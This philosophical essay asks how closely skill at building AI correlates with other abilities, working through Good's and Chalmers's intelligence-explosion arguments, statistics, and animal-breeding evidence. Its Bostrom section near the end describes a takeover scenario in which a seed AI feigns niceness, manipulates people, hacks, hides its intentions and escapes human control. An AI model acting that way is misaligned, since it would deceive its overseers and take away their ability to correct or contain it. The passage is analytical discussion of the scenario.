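# Does skill at building AI go with other cognitive abilities, and how closely?

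## The argument in which correlation matters

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical series of AI systems, each designing a more capable successor, that ends far above human ability. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about the idea since the early 1960s, mostly about whether such a series could start and how long it would last. They have paid less attention to which abilities would grow. The process is driven by design capacity, the ability to create AI systems, which includes programming, engineering and a sense of which research is worth doing. The abilities that people hope for or fear in very advanced AI are mostly different ones, such as curing diseases, planning a war or persuading a government. If those abilities stay the same while design capacity increases greatly, the result will be machines that are superb at building AI systems but not at much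 else.

When discussing whether the other abilities would also rise, people easily confuse two questions. The first is whether people or machines that are good at designing AI also tend to be good at other things. The second is whether raising one ability in a system raises the rest. Answering yes to either question does not guarantee the same answer to the other.

### Good's machine

Neither question arises in the standard statement of the argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added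 that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Good's argument depends on the word "all" in his definition. A machine that beats every human at all intellectual activities is by definition a better designer, chemist and diplomat, so Good doesn't need to show that one skill brings the others. But this is only because he assumes the first machine already has every skill. If engineers instead built a machine that far surpassed every human at designing machines but was mediocre at everything else, it would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, and his argument doesn't settle whether its descendants would be.

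Three years earlier he had published a looser version without the definition. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton or better, educate it, teach it how it is built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively, medicine would make giant strides every month, and the machines, if properly motivated, could even offer useful political and economic suggestions. Good assumed that a machine able to design machines could also contribute to medicine and politics, which is understandable given that he was picturing something like Newton. He also allowed that machines might turn out merely "fantastically useful" for jobs that need a modicum of intelligence and an immense memory, though he thought this unlikely. Such machines would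 have uneven abilities, but he described this outcome as a limit on intelligence and did not consider that some abilities might improve while others did not.

### Chalmers removes intelligence from the argument

Nearly half a century later, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the argument premise by premise in *The Singularity* ("singularity" is his word for the explosion). His first version is still about intelligence. People build a system more intelligent than any human, that system builds a still more intelligent one, and so on, up to systems as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

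This version depends most on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and can therefore design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent again, intelligence grows without limit. If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. Chalmers notes that the thesis could also fail because more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

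A parody of the argument makes it easiest to see how much depends on this thesis. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to the 26 articles that a journal published about his paper, Chalmers recalls a teacher in a Berkeley audience pointing out that one could define a "superteacher" as a teacher who surpasses the teaching activities of any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests as one reason that a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not thereby produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that the limits of the brain may bring diminishing returns anyway. AI design may differ from teaching in both respects, but somebody has to show that it does. Chalmers thought the success of his own argument might depend largely on the proportionality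 thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

Plenty of people doubt that there is any single thing called intelligence, or that a notion drawn from human beings extends to machines. So Chalmers rebuilt the argument without it. In place of intelligence he puts cognitive capacities, meaning any specific abilities that one can compare between systems, and he needs three things of them:

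- There is a self-amplifying capacity, G. Increases in G go along with at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems that have G.
- People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
- There is some other capacity that we care about, H, and large enough increases in G can always produce certain small increases in H.

Given all three, and if nothing stops the systems from using their abilities, G explodes and so does H. Chalmers also gives a formal version, with a strict and a loose reading of the link between G and H. In Good's argument, intelligence was both G and H. In Chalmers's own example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. He writes that it is not unreasonable to hold that we can create systems that program better than we do, that those systems can create better programmers in turn, and that programming ability correlates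 with various kinds of reasoning ability. If so, those reasoning abilities explode too.

Because the argument no longer relies on general intelligence, sceptics about general intelligence can't reject it at the outset. But the link between design skill and other abilities, which Good made true by definition, is now a premise that could be false, and nearly everything of interest depends on it. Chalmers lists the capacities people have in mind when they talk about a singularity: success in science and philosophy, building weapons, seizing control of the world or pacifying it, and happiness. Most of these do not amplify themselves. Being good at making peace, for example, does not make someone good at building a better peacemaker. These capacities would therefore grow explosively only to the extent that they correlate with one that does amplify itself, which Chalmers finds more plausible for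 science than for happiness. Putting intelligence back into the argument would not help, because we would then have to ask what intelligence correlates with. Chalmers guesses that, depending on how it is measured, intelligence might correlate well with calculation and less well with wisdom.

The premise can be relaxed in two ways. First, it is enough for the correlation between G and H to hold within one type of system, as long as all the successors are of that type. Second, it is enough for G to correlate with the ability to build systems that have H, even if G does not correlate with H itself.

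### Three ways to fail

Chalmers sums up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity" and names an obstacle for each term. A structural obstacle means that no interesting capacity amplifies itself, because we are already near the upper limit, we cannot take the first step beyond ourselves, or returns diminish. A manifestation obstacle means that the capacities exist but nobody exercises them, because of a war, a shortage of resources, a ban or disinclination. Chalmers thought manifestation obstacles were the most serious, and that motives were their most likely cause.

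A correlation obstacle occurs when G increases rapidly but other cognitive abilities do not. Programming ability might amplify itself from one generation of AI to the next without an increase in the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace.

Chalmers considers how far cognitive capacities correlate with one another a substantive open question, but he suspects that enough of them will correlate to make any intelligence explosion an interesting one. He reasons that even where the capacity to design AI correlates only weakly with some ability, it will plausibly correlate more strongly with the capacity to create systems that have that ability. He offers no measurements, so this is best read as an informed hunch.

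Whether structural obstacles would prevent an intelligence explosion is a separate question. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come near the human level. He denies only that the growth would keep compounding, arguing that good ideas become harder to find and that a single bottleneck is enough to halt an explosion. Someone who agrees with him could still ask whether a modest rise in design capacity that ends after a few generations would raise other abilities too.

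### What a correlation is

Chalmers uses "correlation" loosely. Psychologists and people who test AI models mostly report something narrower, the correlation coefficient, written r. To calculate r for two tests taken by the same group, you express each score as the number of standard deviations (the usual measure of how spread out scores are) it lies above or below the group's average on that test. You then multiply each person's two figures together and average the products over the group. The result is 1 when the points on a scatter plot lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when there is no straight-line trend.

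At r = 0.3, the plot is a wide cloud with a slight upward tilt. If you pick two people at random, the one who did better on the first test also did better on the second about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Someone two standard deviations above average on the first test, roughly the top 2 per cent, will on average be only 0.6 standard deviations above average on the second, and about one in four such people will be below average on it. These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve.

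At r = 0.8 the cloud of points is long and narrow. Of any two people, the one who scores higher on the first test also scores higher on the second about 80 per cent of the time. Someone two standard deviations above average on the first test is on average 1.6 above on the second, and has under half a per cent chance of falling below average on it. The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, which is 9 per cent at r = 0.3 and 64 per cent at r = 0.8.

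Any correlation below 1 has exceptions, so individual cases are weak evidence of how strong it is. Thorstad remarks that many of Alan Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less capable of designing intelligent systems. That may well be right, and it would mean that the correlation between intelligence and design capacity in people is imperfect, but it could still be strong.

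When psychologists give a large and varied group of people a wide range of mental tests, every test correlates positively with every other, a pattern called the positive manifold. People who are good with words could instead have been bad with numbers, since time spent on one leaves less for the other.

The general factor is a one-number summary of that pattern, and a small invented example shows how to extract it. Say that vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.72, vocabulary and pattern puzzles at 0.54, and arithmetic and pattern puzzles at 0.48. Now suppose that each score mixes one factor common to all three tests with a remainder peculiar to that test, and that the remainders have nothing to do with each other. Call the correlation between a test and the common factor the test's loading. On these assumptions the correlation between two tests has to equal the product of their loadings,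 and the loadings that work are 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.6 for the puzzles:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54, \qquad 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$$

With three tests, there are three correlations and three unknown loadings, so no data are left to check the model. Ten tests give 45 correlations but only ten loadings, so the analyst finds the loadings that fit best and uses the misfit to see how much a single factor leaves out. Psychologists write the general factor as a small g, which is unrelated to Chalmers's capital G.

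A good fit to a table of correlations does not show that a single thing in the head produces them. In a note, Chalmers cites both James Flynn's account of the reasons for believing in a measure like g and Cosma Shalizi's argument that g is a statistical artifact.

### Correlated among whom?

Any value of r describes a particular population. Arguments about AI involve at least three, often without anyone saying which: people; the AI models that exist at one time, from various companies and of various sizes; and the successive systems in one line of descent, each designed by the one before.

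Chalmers's argument is about lines of AI systems in which each system designs the next. People still help design every AI system, so no pure case is available to study yet, and the evidence has to come from people and present-day models. But Chalmers warns that a measure which goes with certain capacities in humans may well not go with them in artificial systems. People have much the same brain design and learn from broadly similar childhoods, while a machine may have learned from material no child ever had. Good had already noticed a similar problem in chess, where he wrote that a machine would sometimes beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, a hollow victory. Beating a grandmaster is good evidence that a human understands chess deeply, but that machine's win would be evidence of memory. Good's remedy was to shuffle the starting positions of the pieces.

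It is no safer to infer from a correlation across models at one time how abilities will change from one generation to the next. Suppose that the companies with the most money train the models that are best at everything. Design capacity and diplomacy will then correlate strongly across all models on sale this year. But within one company, each generation of models may put all its effort into making the next a better designer, and diplomacy may not change.

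Within a line of descent, r is nearly useless. If five successive generations have design scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and diplomacy scores of 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104, the correlation is exactly 1, even though design capacity has grown fivefold and diplomacy by only 4 per cent. The coefficient measures how closely the points lie to a line and ignores the line's steepness, which is most of what matters for an intelligence explosion. Any two quantities that both drift upward over time will show a high r, whether or not they are related.

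Chalmers calls his third condition a correlation, but his wording requires increases in G to *produce* increases in H. Even a strong correlation doesn't establish that causal claim. In the example of the rich companies, money improved both abilities, so training one of their models further on AI design alone might raise its diplomacy score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Nor does a low correlation show that increases in G don't produce increases in H. If one company specialises in design and another in conversation, the two abilities will correlate negatively across their models, even if extra training in design would improve the conversation of both.

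So it matters how G goes up. A system that finds a better general learning method for its successor will probably improve many abilities at once, while one that only writes better exercises in AI design may improve just one. Design capacity could rise by the same amount in both cases.

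## Formal analysis: how strong the link must be

Chalmers ends his discussion of cognitive capacities with a page of definitions and a short proof. This is the only part of his paper that states exactly how G and H must be linked. The required link is weaker in one respect than most people would guess, and stronger in another.

### The definitions and the proof

Chalmers defines a parameter as a function that gives every cognitive system a positive number. A parameter measures a capacity if systems with more of the capacity always get higher numbers. If G measures programming ability, then G(a) is the programming score of system a.

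One parameter can follow another in either of two ways, always within some class of systems, which Chalmers labels φ. G *strictly tracks* H if, whenever a system a in the class has more G than a system b,

$$\frac{H(a)}{H(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

so a system with twice the G has at least twice the H. G *loosely tracks* H if for every level y, however high, there is a level x such that every system in the class with G above x has H above y. (Some systems must actually lie above x, or the condition would be empty.)

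Chalmers measures the ability to create with G′(a), the highest G that a can give to a system it builds. If people score 100 at programming and can build a system that scores 110 but no better, their G is 100 and their G′ is 110. A system is downstream from us if a chain of creations leads from us to it and G rises at every step. G is self-amplifying relative to us if our G′ is higher than our G and G strictly tracks G′ in the systems downstream from us.

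The proof starts with us as AI₀. Our G′ is higher than our G, so we can create a system AI₁ that has more G than we do. Let δ be the ratio of its G to ours, 1.1 in the example. Since AI₁ has δ times our G, strict tracking gives it at least δ times our G′:

$$G'(AI_1) \ge \delta\, G'(AI_0) \ge \delta\, G(AI_1)$$

The second inequality holds because we created AI₁, so its G can't be higher than our G′. AI₁ can therefore create an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G, and the same reasoning applies to AI₂ and all its successors. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times its starting value, so it eventually exceeds any given level. Loose tracking means that for any level of H, some level of G guarantees it. The chain will therefore reach any level of H unless something stops the systems from using their abilities.

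H plays no part in this loop, so its link to G can be very weak. Each extra unit of H may require ten times as much additional G as the last one did, and the conclusion still follows. But loose tracking allows no exceptions and no ceiling on H. Chalmers's informal gloss, that a large enough increase in G can always produce some small increase in H, is too weak unless the small increases have a minimum size. If the successive gains in H are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, H keeps rising but never by more than 2 in total.

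### Relaxing the premises

The links only have to hold long enough to produce an explosion. If a 100-fold rise in G is enough to count as one, and G rises by 10 per cent a generation, G only has to amplify itself for 49 generations. Chalmers also considers a case in which a 100-fold rise in H requires a 1,000-fold rise in G, which takes 73 generations.

Restricting the links to one type of system, φ, is useful only if designers would produce systems of that type anyway, such as systems with a particular architecture. It doesn't help to choose φ so that the link holds by definition, for example by letting φ be the systems that are exactly as good at biology as at programming. Chalmers requires G to strictly track the ability to create φ-systems, so each generation would have to make its successor better at biology as well as at programming, and we still wouldn't know whether it could.

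The third relaxation allows G and H to amplify each other, so that high values of both lead to higher values of each. Suppose the successor's scores for programming and for science both equal 1.1 times √(GH), where G and H are its designer's scores. Starting from 1, both scores rise by 10 per cent a generation indefinitely. If H is instead stuck at 1, G rises to 1.1, then to 1.15, and never gets past 1.21. If designing AI takes a range of abilities, a correlation obstacle is also a structural one, because the lagging ability holds back design as well.

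(The proof also works if G loosely tracks H′, the capacity to create systems with H.)

### What different links deliver

Some invented cases show how much the form of the link matters. In each case, G and H both start at 1, G rises by 10 per cent each generation, and we calculate when H reaches 100. Nobody has measured any of these growth rates, and the figures are only arithmetic. The saturating link in the last row is H = 10G/(G + 9), which rises quickly at first and levels off at 10.

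| How H depends on G | H after 20 generations | H after 49 generations | Generations until H reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to G | 6.7 | 107 | 49 |
| Square root of G | 2.6 | 10.3 | 97 |
| Tenth root of G | 1.2 | 1.6 | 484 |
| Natural logarithm of G, plus 1 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 1,039 |
| Saturating at 10 | 4.3 | 9.2 | never |

Only the proportional link satisfies strict tracking. The two roots and the logarithm satisfy loose tracking, and the saturating link satisfies neither.

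An observer who saw only the first 20 generations would probably misjudge which abilities end up higher. The saturating ability stays ahead of the square-root ability up to generation 46, but it never exceeds 10. The logarithmic ability leads the tenth-root ability for nearly 380 generations, but it takes more than twice as long to reach 100.

Across the starting system and its first 20 successors, the correlation between G and the saturating ability is r = 0.99, so calculating it would not have helped that observer.

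A low r is inconclusive too. Suppose that H varies among today's systems for reasons unrelated to G, but starts to rise in proportion to G once G passes 50 times today's level. Measured today, r would be roughly zero. Yet G loosely tracks H, and H reaches 100 times its present level in generation 90, sooner than with the square-root link. Something like this could happen if an ability needs several skills at once and is useless until the last of them is in place.

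Loose tracking can hold and still be of no practical use. For H to rise 100-fold, G must rise by a factor of 10²⁰ in the tenth-root case and about 10⁴³ in the logarithmic case. If G can rise only so far, the strength of the link matters a great deal. Suppose that H rises as some power of G. If G can rise at most 1,000-fold, a 100-fold rise in H requires a power of at least two-thirds. If G can rise a million-fold, a power of one-third is enough. I think this is the most useful answer to how strong the link must be, and it depends as much on how far G can rise as on the link.

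### When growth runs off to infinity

All of this assumes steady exponential growth. In some models of an intelligence explosion, G grows faster than that and reaches infinity at a finite date. A weak link then causes almost no delay, because every positive power of G, and its logarithm, diverges on the same date as G.

In an example from Chalmers, each generation of machines builds a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. The first generation takes two years to do this, the next takes one year, and the next six months, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. After ten generations, only about a day and a half of the four years remains. Generations 49 and 1,039 both fall within that day and a half, so nobody would notice whether H was proportional to G or to its logarithm.

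*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, explains why this is hard to achieve. A common model sets the growth of capability per unit of time equal to kAᵐ, where A is capability and k and m are constants. Growth is exponential if m is 1, and A reaches infinity at a finite date if m is any higher. But the model treats improvement as continuous, whereas real AI systems improve in generations that each take time. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date, so A stays finite however large the improvements are. For A to reach infinity at a finite date, generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough to add up to a finite total. Times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on do this, but times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink too slowly.

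According to the paper, generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, since training a model or making a new chip takes time whoever is in charge. If so, the number of generations matters after all. At one month per generation, H reaches 100 after about 4 years with the proportional link, 8 years with the square root, 40 with the tenth root and 87 with the logarithm.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also gives a realistic reason why H might saturate. Much recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Programming is among the easier abilities to check this way, unlike diplomacy. Where there is no such check, performance may level off. A measure of progress in a checkable field could then go to infinity while a broader measure of intelligence did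 not, and the "singularity" would just mark when that field's problems were solved.

### The choice of scale

Every number so far depends on how we measure G and H. Chalmers concedes that if his original argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. He replies that the measure should agree reasonably well with our intuitions about intelligence.

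In chess, whether G strictly tracks ability can depend on how ability is measured. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that improves from 2,000 to 2,800 has raised its odds 100-fold and its rating by 40 per cent. If its programming ability doubled in the meantime, G strictly tracked its chess ability as measured by odds but not as measured by Elo.

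*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the problem affects every current measure of AI capability. Such measures can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. The essay's clearest example is the "time horizon" reported by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon was 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the update was 1.3 doublings, compared with about 8 doublings from one minute to 293.

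Loose tracking depends less on the choice of measure than strict tracking does. If a quantity rises without limit, so does its logarithm, so swapping one for the other doesn't affect whether loose tracking holds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls two measures "similar" when neither can grow without limit unless the other does, which is close to saying that each loosely tracks the other. A percentage score is not similar to an open-ended measure, because it stops at 100. For instance, the average time between a system's errors might go to infinity while its reliability rose only to 100 per cent.

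We can avoid most of the trouble by describing H in terms of specific achievements, such as designing a vaccine that works, and asking what level of G would guarantee each one. This only requires us to rank systems, which the essay grants is more or less possible with benchmarks. We would have to give up statements such as "a 100-fold rise in diplomacy", but those probably never meant much.

### The statistical version

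People who appeal to a correlation usually have a simpler calculation in mind. If G and H follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, with correlation r, then a system z standard deviations above average on G is expected to be r × z standard deviations above average on H. Individual systems vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

If r = 0.3, a system 10 standard deviations above today's average on G has an expected H 3 standard deviations above average, with a spread of 0.95. If r = 0.6, its expected H is 6 above, with a spread of 0.8. A system 3 standard deviations above average is better than about 740 out of 741 systems, and one 6 above is roughly one in a billion. So even a weak correlation appears to be enough if G rises far enough.

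The result depends almost entirely on the assumption of normality, which makes expected H a straight-line function of G. For any r above zero, a high enough G therefore gives an expected H as high as you like. In terms of the previous examples, the calculation assumes that H doesn't saturate. Under a normal distribution, only about one case in 10²³ is as far out as 10 standard deviations, so nobody has checked whether the line holds there. The calculation also describes a system found at that level in the existing population, whereas an intelligence explosion would build a new one.

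Even if the line is straight, the best system at G will rarely be the best at H. In *Why the tails come apart* (2015), Gregory Lewis points out that the players with the fastest tennis serves on record were not the best players of their time, and that thousands of American men are taller than the average professional basketball player but don't play professionally. He explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent. The few people 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence will mostly be about average in conscientiousness. Far more people are 3 standard deviations above average in intelligence, so some of them will also be very conscientious, and they will be the richest.

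The gap also widens in proportion to G. At r = 0.5, someone 4 standard deviations up on one trait is expected to be 2 up on the other, and someone 8 up is expected to be 4 up. (Lewis attaches the first of these results to an R-square of 0.5, but it needs r = 0.5, which is an R-square of 0.25.)

This weakens the idea that the leading AI designer would also lead in everything else, but it threatens Chalmers's argument less than it may seem. Expected H still rises with G, and Lewis acknowledges that the tallest candidate remains your best bet if height is all you know.

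A worse possibility is that the relationship itself changes. Under Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several mechanisms, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the difference between two of them. Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall that Lewis describes, and you can correct for it by lowering your estimate. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system out of the range in which the correlation existed, often with little warning, and no correction based on the old r will help.

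The shape of the distribution matters too. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of pushing a measure to its extreme depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. If the tail is long, so that enormous discrepancies are not very rare, further optimisation can be useless for the goal or even harmful. To apply this roughly to design capacity, suppose that a system's design score is the sum of a general ability, which also helps with H, and a narrow knack, which doesn't. If both are normally distributed, a higher design score means more general ability. If the knack has a long tail and general ability does not, the very highest scorers will owe their position almost entirely to the knack, and their general ability will be close to average. Both cases can produce the same r in the middle of the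 range.

### What animal breeders have found

Breeders have long used selection to increase one trait over many generations, and other traits have sometimes risen with it. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966) wrote in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection* that "artificial selection applied to one character almost always leads to changes in others". Geneticists call such a change a correlated response and have a formula for it.

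The formula uses breeding values, the part of an animal's trait that it passes on through its genes. If selection changes trait x by Rₓ in one generation, the expected change in trait y is

$$CR_y = r_A\,\frac{\sigma_{A_y}}{\sigma_{A_x}}\,R_x$$

where the σs are the standard deviations of the breeding values and r_A, the genetic correlation, is the correlation between the breeding values for x and those for y. If you measure each trait in its own genetic standard deviations, the formula says that y changes by r_A times as much as x.

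The correlation that a breeder can see between animals' traits is a different quantity from the genetic correlation. *Lecture 6*, a set of course notes on selection for several traits, gives an example. A breeder picks parents for trait x, and they happen to be 5 units above average on trait y as well. Trait y has a heritability of 0.3, meaning that inherited differences account for 30 per cent of its variation. The offspring's change in y could be positive, negative or zero, depending on the genetic correlation, so the breeder can't predict it by multiplying 0.3 by 5 to get 1.5 units. Good feed, for example, might make the same animals both large and healthy without giving them anything to pass on. The AI counterpart of the genetic correlation would be a correlation between the effects of design changes on G and on H, which a comparison of finished models doesn't directly measure.

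If the genetic correlation stays constant, small effects add up. At r_A = 0.3, a gain of 0.4 genetic standard deviations per generation in x brings a gain of 0.12 in y, or 6 genetic standard deviations after 50 generations. Real experiments fit the general pattern. In *Eleven generations of selection for the duration of fertility*, a study of ducks, the selected trait rose by 4.07 genetic standard deviations by generation 12, and the longest period for which a duck stayed fertile rose by 4.14 without direct selection. Effects do not accumulate when the traits are not genetically correlated. *Effects of selection for fast growth on survival rate during grow-out phase* reports genetic correlations near zero between body size and survival in giant freshwater prawns, and survival hardly changed as breeders selected for growth.

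But the duck study also cautions that the standard prediction is in principle valid for only one generation, because selection can change the correlation it relies on. When breeders select for two traits at once, genes that improve both traits spread first, and soon every animal has them. The remaining variation comes increasingly from genes that help one trait and harm the other. *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures* simulates dairy cattle, including a scenario in which every gene variant under selection is good for both milk and fertility. Both traits kept improving, but the correlation between them still fell from about 0.65 to 0.34 over 50 generations because the variants differed in how much they helped each trait. New conflicts between traits may also appear near a physical limit. *Untangling the positive genetic correlation between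 rainbow trout growth and survival* suggests that long selection for growth could reveal links between growth and health that don't occur in unselected fish.

How fast this happens in practice is uncertain. Weller, Gershoni and Ezra (2022, *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*) looked for it in three decades of Israeli dairy records. They found that the genetic correlation between protein yield and conception was about −0.38 and had not become more negative over that time.

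American Holstein cattle are the best-known case of a neglected trait getting worse. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* describes an unintended decline in fertility during 40 years of selection for milk, starting in 1964. Researchers disagree about whether the genes that raise milk yield also lower fertility, or fertility declined because nobody was selecting for it. *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* found genetic correlations between milk yield and fertility close to zero in the cows it examined, which supports the second explanation, but several earlier studies had found unfavourable correlations.

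Neglect of a trait is easier to fix than an unfavourable correlation, but breeders can still improve two unfavourably correlated traits if they select for both. Israel added conception to its breeding index in 2000. By 2018 the average breeding value for conception had risen by 2.9 per cent, and protein yield had kept rising almost linearly.

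## The indirect route: designing systems with abilities the designer lacks

A system that is good at designing AI might create systems with abilities it lacks, much as cattle breeders can raise milk yield without being able to produce milk. This is Chalmers's best reply to anyone who thinks that the capacity to design AI (G) goes only weakly with other abilities. For a target ability H, G only has to go with H′, the capacity to create systems that have H, rather than with H itself.

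Chalmers uses happiness as an example. He doesn't find it especially plausible that better designers will be happier, but finds it somewhat more plausible that they will be better at creating happy systems. Happiness could then explode along with design capacity, either in the main line of descent, where each system designs the next, or in "a line of offshoots". An offshoot is a system that someone builds for its H, and it need not design anything. Any sufficiently skilled designer can build one from scratch, so H doesn't have to survive from one generation of designers to the next.

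Chalmers also thinks that small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design. He considers the gap in design capacity between Turing and an average human relatively small, yet Turing designs a computer while the average human designs nothing important.

### Creators that their creations outdo

Chess provides the clearest historical case. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The engineers who built it were good amateurs at best, so in Chalmers's notation their H was far below their H′, which was at least level with the world champion. They did get some of the chess knowledge they lacked by hiring grandmasters to play against the machine and work on its openings. Twenty years later, DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with only the rules, played against itself, and within hours was stronger than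 the best conventional chess program of the time.

Evolution is a more extreme case, because it produced every cognitive ability people have without any intelligence or foresight. Chalmers uses this to argue that human-level AI is possible. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, with births and deaths providing feedback throughout.

So H′ can be high where H is low or absent. But Chalmers's argument also needs H′ to keep rising as G rises. His own discussion of "extendible" methods, those that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, contains a counterexample. Two parents who know no mathematics can have a child who becomes a great mathematician, so in a sense their H′ for mathematics is very high. But as Chalmers points out, people can't produce geniuses by getting better at sex. Copying a human brain into a computer has the same limitation, since beyond a certain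 point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent.

### Bostrom's superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom relies on the indirect route in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He accepts that AI systems may have very uneven skills, but argues that a few narrow skills could produce many others. In the words of *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, strong AI research skills "might allow an AI to build its own social skills".

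Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would be useful to an AI trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system has a superpower, in his sense, only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Intelligence amplification matters most for the argument, because a system could use it to acquire the other five. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, researchers build a "seed AI" that gradually comes to do most of the work of improving itself, and during that phase it may develop any superpowers it still lacks. Afterwards it makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes from human control.

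This version is more worrying than Chalmers's offshoots because the designer itself gains the new abilities. A designer that builds a brilliant strategist as a separate system has to get it to cooperate.

Other abilities can also substitute for skill at building AI. One reader commented on *Superintelligence 8* that amplification might not be the only superpower sufficient for takeoff. An AI with superhuman social skills could persuade human AI researchers to work for it, and one good at business or hacking could get the money to pay them. IBM did something similar on a small scale when it hired chess grandmasters.

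### Recognising the ability

Engineering skill is not enough to build a system with H. The designer also needs some way to tell whether a candidate has H. Chess makes this easy, because the rules say who has won and a designer who plays badly can still count wins. Mathematical proofs are similar. A proof-checking program can verify a fully formal proof line by line even if neither the program nor its author could have found it. (It can't say whether the theorem was worth proving.)

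A designer who relies on a poor test of an ability may build a system that passes the test but lacks the ability. Bostrom imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455. According to a blog's notes on *Superintelligence* (2020), he points out that it might consist of special-purpose algorithms that answer standard intelligence-test questions with "superhuman efficiency but not much else". The problem is worse for wisdom, since nobody has even an approximate test for it. A designer could ask people to rate a system's advice, but this would reward advice that sounds wise to the raters. If the aim is to go far beyond human wisdom, the raters will at some point be unable to tell whether the advice is wise.

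Chalmers's own example, happiness, runs into this problem. When he argues that machines can be intelligent, he avoids disputes about their inner lives by stipulating that intelligence is a matter of behaviour. This is reasonable for intelligence, because a machine that behaves superintelligently will transform the world whatever is going on inside it. But a designer could easily train a system to report that it is happy, and the report would be poor evidence that it was. To build happy systems reliably, the designer would need a theory of which systems feel anything, and it isn't obvious that skill at programming would give them one.

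### Getting enough feedback

Even a perfect test is of little use if it is slow. Suppose a designer wants to know whether a change to a chess program has raised its share of wins against the old version from 50 to 55 per cent, ignoring draws. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the designer needs about 780 games, which a few computers can play in an afternoon. If the system instead makes ten-year strategic plans, and the change raises their success rate by the same amount, the designer needs about 780 plans, each carried out for ten years in circumstances that don't depend on one another. Plans about the fate of a whole civilisation can't be tested this way, because there is only one civilisation to try them on.

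Designers can reduce this difficulty by using war games or simulations, testing a strategist on historical decisions whose outcomes it hasn't seen, or splitting a plan into steps that they can check sooner. These substitutes help only to the extent that they resemble the real task, and a strategist may do well in a simulation by exploiting its flaws.

Human examples are another source of data. A system that learns to imitate good diplomats may become a decent diplomat without a score for each negotiation. But more accurate imitation brings it closer to the diplomats' own level, much as improving a brain copy brings it closer to the original. Bostrom's superpowers lie far above human level, and to surpass the diplomats, the system needs feedback on the results of its actions.

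Bostrom's six superpowers differ a good deal in how much feedback they offer. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack worked, and a business can count its profits. Social manipulation takes practice on people, some of whom will notice, which is a problem for an AI in Bostrom's scenario because it has to keep its intentions secret while it prepares. Strategy against the whole world offers the least feedback, so I expect it to be the hardest to acquire by design alone.

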